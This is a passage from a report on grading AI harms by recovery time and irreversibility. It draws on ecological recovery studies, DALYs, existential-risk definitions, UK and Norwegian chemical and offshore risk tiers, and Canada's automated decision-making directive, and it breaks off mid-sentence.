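But *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* points out that the averages cover only the cases that the original researchers judged to have recovered. They do not show how long a newly damaged ecosystem will take to recover. The cases that had not recovered cannot all be counted as permanent losses, either. Jones and Schmitz calculated that 54 percent of the studies with unrecovered variables had probably not run long enough to show whether recovery would occur, while only 5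 percent of all the studies conclusively reported an irreversible shift to another state.

The studies' baselines also varied in quality. Only 20 percent of the studies had data from before the disturbance, and 58 percent used an undisturbed site for comparison. Some researchers may have relied on their own sense of what a recovered ecosystem looks like.

Jones and Schmitz found that, among the variables that had recovered, those with larger initial damage took longer, but this relationship depended entirely on one extreme data point. They suggest that recovery time may depend more on ecosystem type than on the size of the damage. If AI harms behaved similarly, a magnitude scale would be a poor guide to recovery time, which would be a reason to record both. The evidence is thin, however, since few of the studies had the data for this comparison.

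The second review, *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier, Holly Jones and colleagues, 2017), measured what is missing while an ecosystem recovers, using 3,035 sampling plots from 348 studies. For each measure, it took a value near the start of recovery, a later value and a reference value from an undisturbed ecosystem or from before the damage. The recovery debt is the average yearly shortfall against the reference, essentially the cumulative loss divided by the years of recovery.

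| Measure | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|
| Number or mass of organisms | 46–51% |
| Species diversity | 27–33% |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% |

The average recovery period behind these figures was 22 years for organisms and 16 for diversity. A forest that has 50 percent fewer birds than normal for 22 years has lost the equivalent of 11 years of birds, even if every species is back at the end. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues conclude that developers should not be free to destroy a habitat merely because they promise to restore one later.

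Their figures also have weaknesses. The studies differed widely, and 79 percent of the measurements lacked the information needed to calculate their variance. The team treated values above the reference as harmful, which makes sense for nitrogen in a polluted lake but less obviously for a temporary abundance of insects.

Both reviews measure recovery from the end of the disturbance, so they leave out the damage done during it. In the 2017 data, the median disturbance lasted six years and the mean was 29. Many of these recoveries would be much longer if measured from the onset of harm.

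Newer work has applied recovery debt to single ecosystems with better baselines. *Resilience to Hurricanes Is High in Mangrove Blue Carbon Forests* (2025) compares the carbon exchange of mangroves in the four years after a hurricane with the average for the year before it. A single year can serve as the baseline because undisturbed mangroves, unlike most social systems, vary little.

### Timing the recovery of trust and institutions

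Dakos and colleagues note that measuring a return time directly requires a well-defined shock and clear knowledge of when the system is back at equilibrium. Public trust in a benefits agency meets neither condition, and nobody has measured a λ for it that a grader could use.

The same survey results can be consistent with very different recovery times, depending on the equilibrium assumed. Suppose 60 percent of people trust the agency before its AI model fails, 40 percent just afterwards and 50 percent two years later. If the equilibrium is 60 percent, trust has regained half its loss in two years, so λ is 0.35 and 95 percent recovery will take 8.6 years. But if trust was already falling by two points a year, it would have reached 56 percent by then without the failure. The gap has therefore shrunk from 20 points to six, λ is 0.60, and 95 percent recovery will take five years. And if the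 failure has moved public opinion to a new equilibrium of 50 percent, trust will never return to 60 percent by itself.

Unlike lakes, people also adapt on purpose. After the scandal, the agency might hire caseworkers to check every fraud flag, so the system would have a different λ when the next error occurred. Adaptation can also be mistaken for recovery. If wrongly accused families stop applying for benefits, complaints fall back to their old level even though the families are no better off.

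Returning to the old state may not be desirable. Suppose the agency's human caseworkers had already been rejecting valid claims from immigrants before it bought the model. A full return would restore that injustice. Ecologists have a milder version of this problem, because the "undisturbed" state in their data may already be a damaged one. Jones and Schmitz report that many restoration projects no longer aim for a pre-human landscape and instead use present-day sites as targets. A grader can still time the return to a stated baseline to compare harms, but an agency should not make that baseline its goal for reform.

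These objections are strong reasons not to calculate an institution's recovery time from the equation, but weaker reasons not to track how its recovery from small incidents changes. If the agency took a median of three days to correct a wrongful decision last year and takes nine days now, its ability to repair errors has probably weakened, and we can see this without knowing λ or where a tipping point lies. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* (van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach in ecology, treating slow recovery from local damage as an indicator of lost resilience. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes likewise recommend checking rates of return directly, because rising variance may only mean that the outside world has become more turbulent.

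The agency would have to compare similar errors handled in similar ways. Corrections might take longer because the easy errors have disappeared, or because staff now investigate each case properly. A similar agency without the AI model could serve as a control, like Carpenter's untouched lake. Even a real slowdown would reflect the agency's condition and would not by itself make any one error more severe.

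Fast recovery from small incidents can also be misleading, as it was in the grasslands. If a hospital's AI scheduling system fails for a few minutes each month, staff may become very good at restarting it but forget how to schedule operations by hand. The hospital's recorded recovery times would keep getting shorter even as it became less able to cope with a failure that lasts a week.

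## Death, disclosure and other harm that cannot be repaired

Some victims never return to the baseline, for different reasons. The reason affects how the harm should be graded, and recording all their recovery times as infinite would leave it out.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough, because time runs only one way. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. By the same reasoning, even the households in the benefits case that later recovered permanently lost the months they went without money. A usable baseline therefore has to describe a condition, such as having a home and no debts, because lost time cannot be restored. A grader has to record lost time separately, such as the child's two years in temporary housing.

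Reversibility is also a matter of degree. Sunstein notes that people can restore even a lost forest, sometimes at great expense, so it is often more useful to ask what reversal would cost than whether it is possible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that some effects fade by themselves once people stop causing them, so a loss that nobody can actively undo may still end.

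### Four kinds of permanent loss

When someone dies, the recovery time is strictly speaking undefined, because nobody is left to return to the baseline. The victim's family may recover in some respects, for example by replacing the lost income, but that is the family's recovery, not the victim's.

After a disclosure, the victim is alive but can no longer control who knows the information. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant emails a patient's HIV diagnosis to her employer. The clinic can ask the employer to delete the email but cannot make him forget the diagnosis. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedy is enough. The patient has this problem whenever she misses a promotion, because she cannot tell whether the diagnosis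 played a part.

The harm from a disclosure can end even though the disclosure itself is permanent. A stolen card number is useless once the bank has replaced the card, and a secret merger plan stops being sensitive when the companies announce it, but a diagnosis may stay sensitive for life. A grader therefore learns more by asking how long the information can hurt someone than by asking whether the disclosure can be undone.

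Publishing a model's weights is permanent in another way. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. The developer can take down its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded. Publication may not have harmed anyone yet, but it creates a lasting possibility of harm, and each later misuse has its own victims, onset and recovery time. The danger can also shrink, for instance if software companies fix the flaws the model can exploit.

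A society may recover in a different form. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as an example of a catastrophe that allows eventual recovery. Europe's population grew back over the following centuries, but in much of western Europe serfdom declined and never returned. Someone who uses population as the baseline would date the recovery to the year it regained its old size, but by the baseline of the medieval social order, which few people today would want back, Europe never recovered.

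These differences make it hard to rank whole categories of harm by permanence. Khan and Prithula rank 11 categories, from environmental harm as the most irreversible to financial harm as the least. They place damage to physical infrastructure second, ahead of physical and medical harm, even though they call infrastructure damage "partially reversible" and the medical category includes death. The order makes more sense if the infrastructure category includes deaths from a dam collapse, for example, but then the permanent part of the harm is medical. A grader would do better to judge each loss in an incident separately.

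### One death and a one-hour outage

Permanent harm also raises probably the most damaging objection to using recovery time alone, which is that it can produce clearly wrong grades. Suppose a city's AI traffic controller fails and shows green in every direction for an hour, causing crashes that injure 300 people but kill nobody. On the same day, a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, who dies. If the grader times the signals, the traffic failure has a recovery time of one hour and looks minor. The cyclist's death has no finite recovery time, so it goes in the top class alongside a pandemic that kills a million people.

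One reply is to time the recovery of the injured people instead of the signals. The signals recovered in an hour, but suppose 280 of the injured people need three months and the other 20 have permanent injuries. The traffic failure then no longer looks minor. However, if the grader times the last victim to recover, the traffic failure falls in the top class with the cyclist and the pandemic. Most large incidents would also fall in that class, because among thousands of victims somebody is likely to suffer permanent harm.

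The median recovery time for the traffic failure is three months, which doesn't show that 20 people never recover. The grader could report both that half the victims had recovered by three months and that 7 percent never will. This describes the incident well but still doesn't rank it. Ranking by percentage would put the robot accident above the traffic failure, because the robot's only victim, a cyclist, never recovers, so the grader also needs the number of people.

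### A floor for permanent harm

A second reply is to count permanence only when a harm is also large. Sunstein argues that an irreversible change deserves special precautions only if it is for the worse and is large enough. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but does not call for special precautions. He compares this with the rule US courts apply to preliminary injunctions, which requires the threatened harm to be serious as well as irreparable.

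The floor is hard to place on the five-level scale. A floor at level 3 would keep wisdom teeth and deleted holiday photos out of the top class, but it would let in any single death, which is already level 3. A floor at level 4 would exclude the cyclist's death, but also an accident that killed 90 people. No floor would help with the traffic failure, because its grade is too low.

Sunstein also describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier of magnitude, which is similar to the rule that moves a harm up one tier for slow recovery. Such a rule limits how much permanence can add to a harm's severity, so one death no longer gets the same grade as a million. But the scale's column for physical harm already counts deaths, and because every death is permanent, moving deaths up a tier would count their permanence twice.

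The rule works better for bands that mix temporary and permanent harm, such as level 2, which covers both a broken arm and a spinal injury. The traffic failure starts at level 2 because nobody died. Its 20 permanent injuries would raise it to level 3, tying it with the cyclist's death if deaths stay at that level. This result is still rough, but far more sensible than the one recovery time gives alone.

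### Counting permanent loss in healthy years

The third reply is to convert permanent loss into finite units. Health researchers do this with the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life. The World Health Organization uses DALYs to compare the burden of diseases that kill with that of diseases that disable. The basic formula is:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability × disability weight

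The years of life lost are the years that the dead would otherwise have lived. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. Suppose the cyclist would have lived another 40 years, as would the 20 people with permanent injuries, and give the temporary injuries an illustrative weight of 0.1 and the permanent ones 0.3:

| Harm | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
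| Cyclist's death | 1 × 40 years | 40 |
| 280 temporary injuries | 280 × 0.25 years × 0.1 | 7 |
| 20 permanent injuries | 20 × 40 years × 0.3 | 240 |

The traffic failure causes a loss of 247 DALYs, about six times as many as the cyclist's death. A pandemic that killed a million people with the same life expectancy as the cyclist would cause a loss of 40 million. The measure puts all three in a plausible order.

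DALYs can give death a finite severity because the baseline ends too. Without the accident, the cyclist would still have died about 40 years later. On a recovery curve, the cyclist's health drops to zero and stays there, but the line for full health also stops after 40 years, so the area between them is finite. Using DALYs therefore answers the objection, but only by replacing recovery time with cumulative loss as the measure of severity.

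They also build in moral judgements. The death of an 80-year-old with nine years left would count for less than a quarter of the cyclist's. Four permanent injuries of the kind in the table would outweigh one death. Early versions of the measure discounted future years by 3 percent a year, which would cut the cyclist's 40 years to about 23. The Global Burden of Disease study, which publishes the best-known DALY estimates, later dropped the discounting. It bases its disability weights largely on surveys in which people judge which of two hypothetical people is healthier. A severity scale for AI harm using these weights would depend on those judgements.

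DALYs cover only health, so they leave out most of what the patient loses when her employer learns her diagnosis. Inventing a similar unit for everything else might not help. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that the species is unique and that they don't value it the way they value money, though they need not think it infinitely valuable. A grader who accepts this could use DALYs for deaths and injuries and simply list other permanent losses beside them.

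### The extra cost of an irreversible choice

Irreversibility also matters while somebody is still deciding whether to risk a harm. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage if better information is on its way. Sunstein retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest. The authorities could preserve the forest now and still allow logging later, but if they allowed logging now, they couldn't use anything they later learned about the forest's value.

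The OECD's *Quasi-option value* sets out the argument with two periods, and its method also fits a decision about publishing model weights. Suppose publication would bring users $10 million of benefits in each of two years. There is a 30 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case criminals will do $50 million of damage with it in the second year if the weights are public by then. Tests will show by the end of the first year whether it is dangerous. Leaving out discounting, the developer's choices have these values to society, in millions of dollars:

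| Choice | Model is safe (70%) | Model is dangerous (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the tests, then decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth $7 million, because the developer publishes in the second year only if the model turns out to be safe. Publishing now is worth $5 million and never publishing is worth nothing, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that compared only those two choices would favour publishing now. The OECD calls the $2 million gain from waiting, over the better of the two immediate choices, the quasi-option value.

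Waiting has an advantage only because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. If the developer could recall every copy after a year, it should publish at once, collect $10 million in the first year and continue only if the model proved safe, a plan worth $17 million. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains the asymmetry with a "bad-news principle": a developer that waited can still publish after good news, but one that has already published cannot reverse the decision after bad news.

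With these figures, waiting is better than publishing now whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 25 percent. The ordinary comparison, which ignores the option of waiting, rules out publication only above 40 percent, so it gives the wrong answer for any risk between 25 and 40 percent.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

The argument fails if the developer will learn nothing. If the tests cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, publishing in the second year would have an expected value of minus $5 million, so a developer that waited would never publish and would end up with nothing. Publishing now would still be worth $5 million. The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Pindyck similarly notes that irreversibility is irrelevant under certainty, because a developer that knew all the consequences would never learn anything that made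 it regret its choice.

Waiting to learn more can also be the worse choice. If the chance of danger is only 10 percent, publishing now is worth $15 million and waiting is worth $9 million, because the developer would lose more in first-year benefits by waiting than it would save by avoiding the rare disaster.

Waiting can also cause irreversible loss. Suppose hospitals would use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, and a year's delay would cause $5 million in permanent harm from attacks they could have prevented. That lowers the value of waiting to $2 million, so publishing at once is better again. A developer that considered only the permanence of publication would overlook the harm from delay. Sunstein gives the example of nuclear power, which can reduce irreversible climate change but has irreversible risks of its own.

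Economists have argued for decades about whether irreversibility favours cutting greenhouse gas emissions early or waiting. The gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut early. But a power company cannot recover money spent on equipment to reduce emissions, which is a reason to wait until the benefits are clearer. Pindyck's review found that several models without catastrophic damage favoured smaller or later cuts. Models that included a catastrophe could favour earlier and deeper cuts, but only if higher concentrations strongly raised its likelihood. He concluded that research up to 2006 had not settled which effect was larger.

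The result from Arrow and Fisher, and from Henry, covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in a straight line. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that it also holds widely when people can choose any amount and benefits follow a curve. They accept two exceptions, one of which is a person who saves for the future and strongly dislikes uneven spending. This person may save less now if they expect to learn more about investment returns, even though saving more would leave more options open.

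Even where the argument holds, the extra cost may be modest. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions of value, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD knows of few other estimates.

Lost option value should count when someone is deciding whether to allow an irreversible action, but it should not add to the severity grade of a past incident. If a developer publishes dangerous weights and criminals use them, the fact that the developer could have waited does not make the victims' losses any larger.

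### Permanence in definitions of existential catastrophe

Philosophers who study threats to humanity also put permanence at the top of the scale. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or severely and permanently reduces their chances of living the kind of life they want. Examples of terminal harm are death, permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison for one person, and genocide for a whole people. A terminal risk to all of humanity is an existential risk.

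Bostrom's later *Existential Risk* defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing well. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

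The baseline in both definitions is what humanity could become, not the state it was in before the disaster. So a society that rebuilds in a different form has recovered if its prospects are as good as before, but one that regains its old population and wealth under a dictatorship nobody can ever remove has not. Grey and Segerie count such a regime as an existential risk, although it might come to power without killing many people.

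Suppose a disaster kills four billion people and the survivors need 300 years to rebuild. The deaths are permanent, but the disaster is not an existential catastrophe on these definitions, because civilisation survives. Grey and Segerie would call it catastrophic, their term for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery. How much worse extinction would be depends largely on how much weight we give to people not yet born. Someone who counts all future generations equally may think extinction many times worse, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today may think it roughly twice as bad, since it kills twice as many of them.

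Nobody could check soon after a collapse whether the loss was permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by what happens or by the prospects at the time. If a collapse leaves humanity a 5 percent chance of rebuilding and the survivors succeed, it may count as an existential catastrophe under the second definition but not under the first. A grader 50 years after the collapse could use only the prospects. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers is possible but extremely unlikely. If that is right, the recovery time for almost any collapse short of extinction is finite, though it may be centuries.

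The endurable class therefore covers a wide range. Bostrom's examples include a recession in one country and the thinning of the ozone layer, and a collapse followed by 300 years of rebuilding would also belong there. Recovery time can rank these disasters against one another, which definitions based on permanence do not do.

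## How chemical and offshore safety rules turn recovery time into risk tiers

Companies that store dangerous chemicals or drill for oil have to decide in advance how often they can allow an accident of a given size. In the UK and Norway, this depends partly on how long nature would need to recover. The tolerable frequency is the highest yearly rate at which a regulator accepts harm of a given tier, and safety engineers lower it as the recovery time gets longer.

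### The Environmental Harm Index

The Environmental Harm Index (EHI) puts recovery time into a formula. DETR's *Management of Harm to the Environment* (1998), a research report for the UK environment department, proposed it for accidental chemical spills into rivers, lakes and estuaries. The consultancy AEA Technology developed the index with advice from regulators and industry. It compares a spill with a reference accident that would have a significant impact:

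EHI = (C / Cref) × (S / Sref) × (T / Tref)

C measures severity as the concentration of the chemical in the water near the release. Its reference value is the concentration that kills half the animals of the most sensitive species in laboratory tests. S is the size of the area contaminated above a dangerous level, and T is the recovery time. The reference values for a river are 10 kilometres for S and five years for T.

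A hypothetical spill that reaches twice the lethal concentration, contaminates five kilometres of river and takes 15 years to recover from would have an index of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Because the index multiplies these terms, a spill of the same concentration with a five-year recovery would have to contaminate 15 kilometres to score as high.

An assessor who follows the standard method would actually get 4 for this spill, because the method sorts recovery times into categories and gives each category a single value:

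| Expected recovery time | Value used for T | T / Tref |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.1 years | 0.02 |
| Weeks to 1 year | 1 year | 0.2 |
| 1 to 5 years | 5 years | 1 |
| 5 to 20 years | 20 years | 4 |
| Permanent | 50 years | 10 |

A 15-year recovery counts as 20 years unless the assessor can justify using 15. The categories are deliberately cautious, so even a six-year recovery counts as 20.

AEA Technology chose the category by expert judgement because it found very little research on how aquatic ecosystems recover, and the existing models were too complex for a tool meant for non-experts. The team acknowledged that these difficulties were a reason to leave recovery time out, but kept it because the public might see it as the most important part of the harm.

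Counting permanent damage as 50 years keeps the index finite, but the number is a convention. Under it, a river that never recovers counts as two and a half times as bad as one that recovers in 20 years, and that ratio has no ecological basis.

The three terms have equal weight because, according to DETR, no alternative seemed both more useful and generally acceptable. People consulted during the project had quite different views on the weights, and the report recommended further work on them.

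Equal weights do not give the terms equal influence, however, as a real accident in Wales shows. About 1,000 kilograms of an industrial chemical, kymene, spilled into the rivers Llynfi and Ogmore and killed all the salmon and trout along 14.5 kilometres. The modelled concentration was 75.6 milligrams per litre, against a lethal value of 0.7, and recovery took five years:

(75.6 / 0.7) × (14.4 / 10) × (5 / 5) = 108 × 1.44 × 1 = 156

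The index depends almost entirely on the concentration, which can be thousands of times its reference value. The standard recovery values can multiply the index by at most ten.

DETR reports nine such calculations for seven past river accidents. The index tended to be higher where more fish died and costs were greater, which the report cites as support for the method. But the time ratio was 1 in every calculation, sometimes because nobody knew the recovery time and the assessors assumed five years. The comparison therefore tested the severity and size terms but not the recovery time term.

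Four hypothetical releases into an estuary show the effect of the time term more clearly. The chemicals would have stayed in the upper layer of water, and fish could have returned within days, so the assessors set T at seven days, which divided each index by 250. A benzene release scored 28 instead of 6,890, and the lower figure fits better with the chemical company's view that the damage would be observable but limited. The result is sensitive to the choice of T, though. With the standard value for "days", 0.1 years, the same release would have scored 138.

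### From an index to a tolerable frequency

DETR suggests that an index of at least 100 indicates a potential major accident to a river, and that such accidents should have an expected frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years at each site. Whether the benzene release would reach this threshold depends on the value the assessors chose for "days", although the report leaves open whether the threshold applies to estuaries.

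The frequency came from a government advisory committee on major hazards. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, the committee had described one serious accident in 10,000 years at a plant as just on the borderline of acceptability. AEA Technology extended this point into a line on which the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the index:

tolerable frequency per year = 0.01 / EHI

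Doubling the recovery time doubles the index and so halves the tolerable frequency. For an accident like the Welsh spill, with an index of 156, the limit is about once in 15,600 years. If the same damage were permanent, the index would be 1,560 and the limit about once in 156,000 years.

Risks a hundred times below the line are of minimal concern. The operator must make risks between these two levels "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting further safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

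A limit for each site can still allow many accidents across a country. If 1,000 sites each averaged one major accident every 10,000 years, the country would average one every ten years. DETR cites anecdotal evidence that the UK was having about one major accident a year, and describes its limit as a starting point that experience might change. Risks would add up in the same way for AI, because thousands of organisations may use one model.

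### The matrix of severity and duration

UK industry now mostly uses a matrix instead of the index. The Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), a joint body of companies, trade unions and regulators, wrote the guideline *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments* for sites covered by the UK's major-accident regulations (COMAH). The guideline is not compulsory, but *ICAM do more* (Davy, 2018) describes it as the de facto approach at these sites.

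A harm has to pass two thresholds to count as a major accident to the environment. One combines extent and severity, and the other is for duration. For a river, the damage must lower the water's official chemical or ecological status by a class along more than two kilometres, and natural recovery must take more than a year. The assessor then finds the level of the accident from both measures:

| Length of river affected | Recovery in 1–10 years | Recovery in 10–20 years | Recovery in over 20 years |
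|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 km | A | B | C |
| 10–200 km | B | C | D |
| Over 200 km | C | D | D |

Each level has two limits, which apply to the total risk that one site poses to one receptor, such as a river or a nature reserve:

| Level | Intolerable if more often than once in | Broadly acceptable if less often than once in |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| B | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
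| C | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| D | 100,000 years | 10 million years |

Between the two limits, the operator has to show that the risk is ALARP.

Suppose a pesticide tank stands beside a river. In the worst credible case, a leak would lower the river's ecological status by one class along 15 kilometres, and the river would need 12 years to recover. This is a level C accident, so the site must keep its frequency below once in 10,000 years. If the river needed only eight years to recover, the accident would be level B and the limit would be once in 1,000 years. It would not be a major accident if recovery took eight months.

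Moving up one band of duration has the same effect as moving up one band of severity, until the matrix reaches its top level. The matrix therefore gives duration and severity equal weight, as the index does, but in steps. A rule that raises an AI harm by one tier when recovery time passes a cut-off would work the same way and, like the matrix, could have several cut-offs.

Davy, a safety consultant, compared the levels with the frequencies at which fatal accidents are tolerated under UK guidance. Levels A to D correspond to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The environmental limits change in large steps, so an accident just short of level C is tolerated at ten times the frequency of one just above it, whereas the limits for 99 and 100 deaths are almost the same.

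The duration bands differ between receptors. Land usually recovers more slowly than surface water, so its bands start at three, 20 and 50 years. A 15-year recovery therefore falls in the middle band for a river but the lowest for a meadow. For historic buildings, the lower bands depend on whether repair takes more or less than three years. The upper two are for buildings that nobody can rebuild, with World Heritage sites in the top band and all others in the one below, so permanent losses are ranked by the value of the building rather than by time.

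CDOIF suggests treating recovery as complete once more than 80 percent of the damage is gone, because complete ecological recovery is hard to judge. The choice of threshold can change the level. If the river follows the simple return-time equation from ecology and takes 12 years to recover from 80 percent of the damage, it will take about 22 years to reach 95 percent, which would make the spill level D. If the water and the wildlife recover at different times, the assessor uses the longer time.

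Because of the double threshold, a spill that damages 300 kilometres of river is not a major accident under the guideline if the river recovers in 11 months, though other pollution laws may still apply. An AI severity scale with the same rule could leave out a two-day nationwide failure of card payments. The rule is easier to defend for chemical sites because they assess danger to people separately and so don't have to assign deaths to a duration band.

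### Why a promised clean-up cannot lower the tier

The assessor chooses the level based on the unmitigated consequence, which is the worst credible outcome with no safeguards and no clean-up, and counts only natural recovery. The accident remains at level C even if the owner of the pesticide tank promises to remove contaminated sediment and restock the fish so that the river recovers in four years instead of 12.

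Without this rule, the promise would move the accident to level B and raise the tolerable frequency tenfold. It would then count as much as a physical barrier that works nine times out of ten, even though the company had not yet cleaned anything up.

The safeguards count at the next stage, when the operator works out how often the harm would occur. Suppose the tank fails once in 1,000 years, which is ten times too often for level C. A wall around the tank and a second barrier around the site each fail to hold the leak one time in ten. If the barriers fail independently, the pesticide reaches the river once in 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 years. That puts the risk in the middle zone, where the operator must show that it is ALARP. The operator can also count the clean-up at this stage if it would speed up recovery.

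CDOIF asks operators to compare the risk with and without safeguards, because the gap shows how much depends on keeping those safeguards in working order. Operators also have to add up the risk from all the independent accidents that could reach a given level or a higher one. In the guideline's example, a site has a tank that could fail in three ways and a warehouse that could burn down once in 1,000 years. The fire and the worst tank failure are both level B, and together they just exceed the limit for that level. The fire accounts for more than 99 percent of the total, so the operator should look there first for improvements. A barrier that catches nine out of ten polluted run-offs from the fire brings the risk down to the middle zone.

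Graham (2017), in *Practical application of the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industry Forum (CDOIF) Guideline*, describes how the Sellafield nuclear site applied the guideline to its chemicals. The assessors first assessed the risks without counting containment, isolation or operator action. They then examined the highest-risk facilities in detail and listed the safeguards separately. They concluded that all the major accidents they had identified were tolerable if the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and they found more ways to reduce it.

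An AI developer has a similar reason to assume that repairs will work. It could grade the deletion of a customer's database as minor because a backup exists, even though the backup might be corrupt. Under the chemical safety rule, the developer would have to grade the deletion as if nobody could restore the data, then count the backup as a safeguard with its own failure rate.

But this rule is hard to apply to digital harms because databases, unlike rivers, cannot recover without human repair. If no repairs were assumed, almost every deleted file or false fraud marker would be permanent, and most digital harms would fall in the longest duration band. Anyone who applies the matrix to AI scenarios therefore needs to decide which repairs to assume. One option is to count only repairs that victims could make without the developer's help, such as restoring files from their own copies.

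### The drinking-water rule

For drinking water, the guideline combines people and time in one number. An interruption passes the threshold for severity if it lasts at least two hours and

people affected × hours without water > 1,000

A two-hour interruption meets the threshold if it affects 600 people (1,200 person-hours) but not if it affects 400 (800 person-hours). The next severity band starts at 10 million person-hours and the top band at a billion, which an interruption affecting a city of a million people would reach after about six weeks.

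Person-hours, like the customer-hours of a failed payment service, do not show how long each person goes without service. The two-hour minimum also excludes shorter interruptions, however many people they affect.

Drinking water is also an exception to the duration threshold. Harm to a drinking-water source goes into the second-highest duration band if it lasts less than six years and the highest if it lasts longer. The two-hour interruption for 600 people is therefore level B, the same as 15 years of damage to five kilometres of river. CDOIF acknowledges that the severity calculation for water already includes duration, so the matrix counts it twice. The working group took the six-year boundary from the reporting cycle of a European water law, so it also has little to do with recovery.

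### The Norwegian offshore criterion

Norway's offshore industry has used the criterion that environmental damage should last a negligible time compared with the expected interval between accidents that cause such damage. This links recovery time to frequency without a separate measure of severity. The idea appears in NORSOK Z-013, the Norwegian petroleum industry's standard for risk analysis. Assessors usually sort the damage into four bands by recovery time.

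The criterion needs a number for "negligible". If we take it to mean 5 percent and choose a typical recovery time for each band, the shortest tolerable intervals are:

| Damage | Recovery time | Typical value | Shortest interval between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Up to 1 year | 6 months | 10 years |
| Moderate | 1–3 years | 2 years | 40 years |
| Significant | 3–10 years | 5 years | 100 years |
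| Serious | Over 10 years | 20 years | 400 years |

The percentage is the share of time the environment spends in a damaged state. If accidents that each take five years to recover from happen once a century, that share is about 5 percent. The limits in the British index and the matrix have no rationale this clear.

On this reading, the Norwegian criterion is much more lenient than the British matrix. It would allow the pesticide spill, with its 12-year recovery, once in 240 years, while the matrix allows it at most once in 10,000 years. The two limits would match only if "negligible" meant about 0.1 percent.

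Of the three methods, the Norwegian one is closest to grading harm by recovery time alone, and it has some of the same problems. The size of the damage matters only if larger damage takes longer to repair, and there is little ecological evidence that it does. Permanent damage has no tolerable frequency, because no interval between incidents is long enough to make the recovery time negligible. The criterion also barely accounts for the combined effect of many installations. If 20 of them could damage the same coast independently, and each left it damaged for the permitted 5 percent of the time, the coast would be damaged about 64 percent of the time.

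### Estimating recovery without help

The British matrix uses the time nature would take to recover without a clean-up. People clean up after most serious accidents, so the records of those accidents show only assisted recovery. Davy lists this among the reasons environmental accidents are harder to assess than accidents that injure people, and says that natural recovery is "difficult to estimate empirically". Weather, tides and seasons can change the outcome, and species respond differently to the same chemical.

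He ran into the problem when he graded past accidents to compare their costs. Most of the records were incomplete. Where the duration was missing, he used guidance published in 2017 by the Energy Institute, an industry body. If the guidance did not suit the accident, he used his own judgement or reports that experts and regulators wrote at the time. As a last resort, he assumed that without the clean-up the harm would have been one category worse than the observed harm.

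This rule of thumb corrects in the right direction, since a successful clean-up makes an accident look milder. But it applies the same one-category correction whether workers removed nearly all of the chemical or almost none. For a harm that would otherwise be level B, the correction alone makes the tolerable frequency ten times lower.

CDOIF's broad bands partly address this problem by reducing the precision an assessor needs. CDOIF accepts estimates based on cautious assumptions for a first screening, and expects a more detailed study only if the risk still looks significant. The pesticide spill is in the same level whether the river would recover in 12 years or 19. But if the true figure is nine years, the spill belongs in level B, and the site has been working to a limit ten times stricter than the guideline requires.

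## Duration and reversibility in government rules for AI

Some governments already consider how long an AI system's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. Canadian federal departments answer questions about both when they calculate how much human supervision a system needs. In the European Union, reversibility is one factor in deciding which uses of AI count as high-risk, and irreversibility is part of the definition of a failure that companies must report.

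### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a work permit or pay a benefit. It applies to simple rule-based programs as well as AI. Each system has one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards.

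The descriptions of the levels have mentioned reversibility and duration since 2019. The same phrases were still there in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat, which maintains the rules, proposed new wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024):

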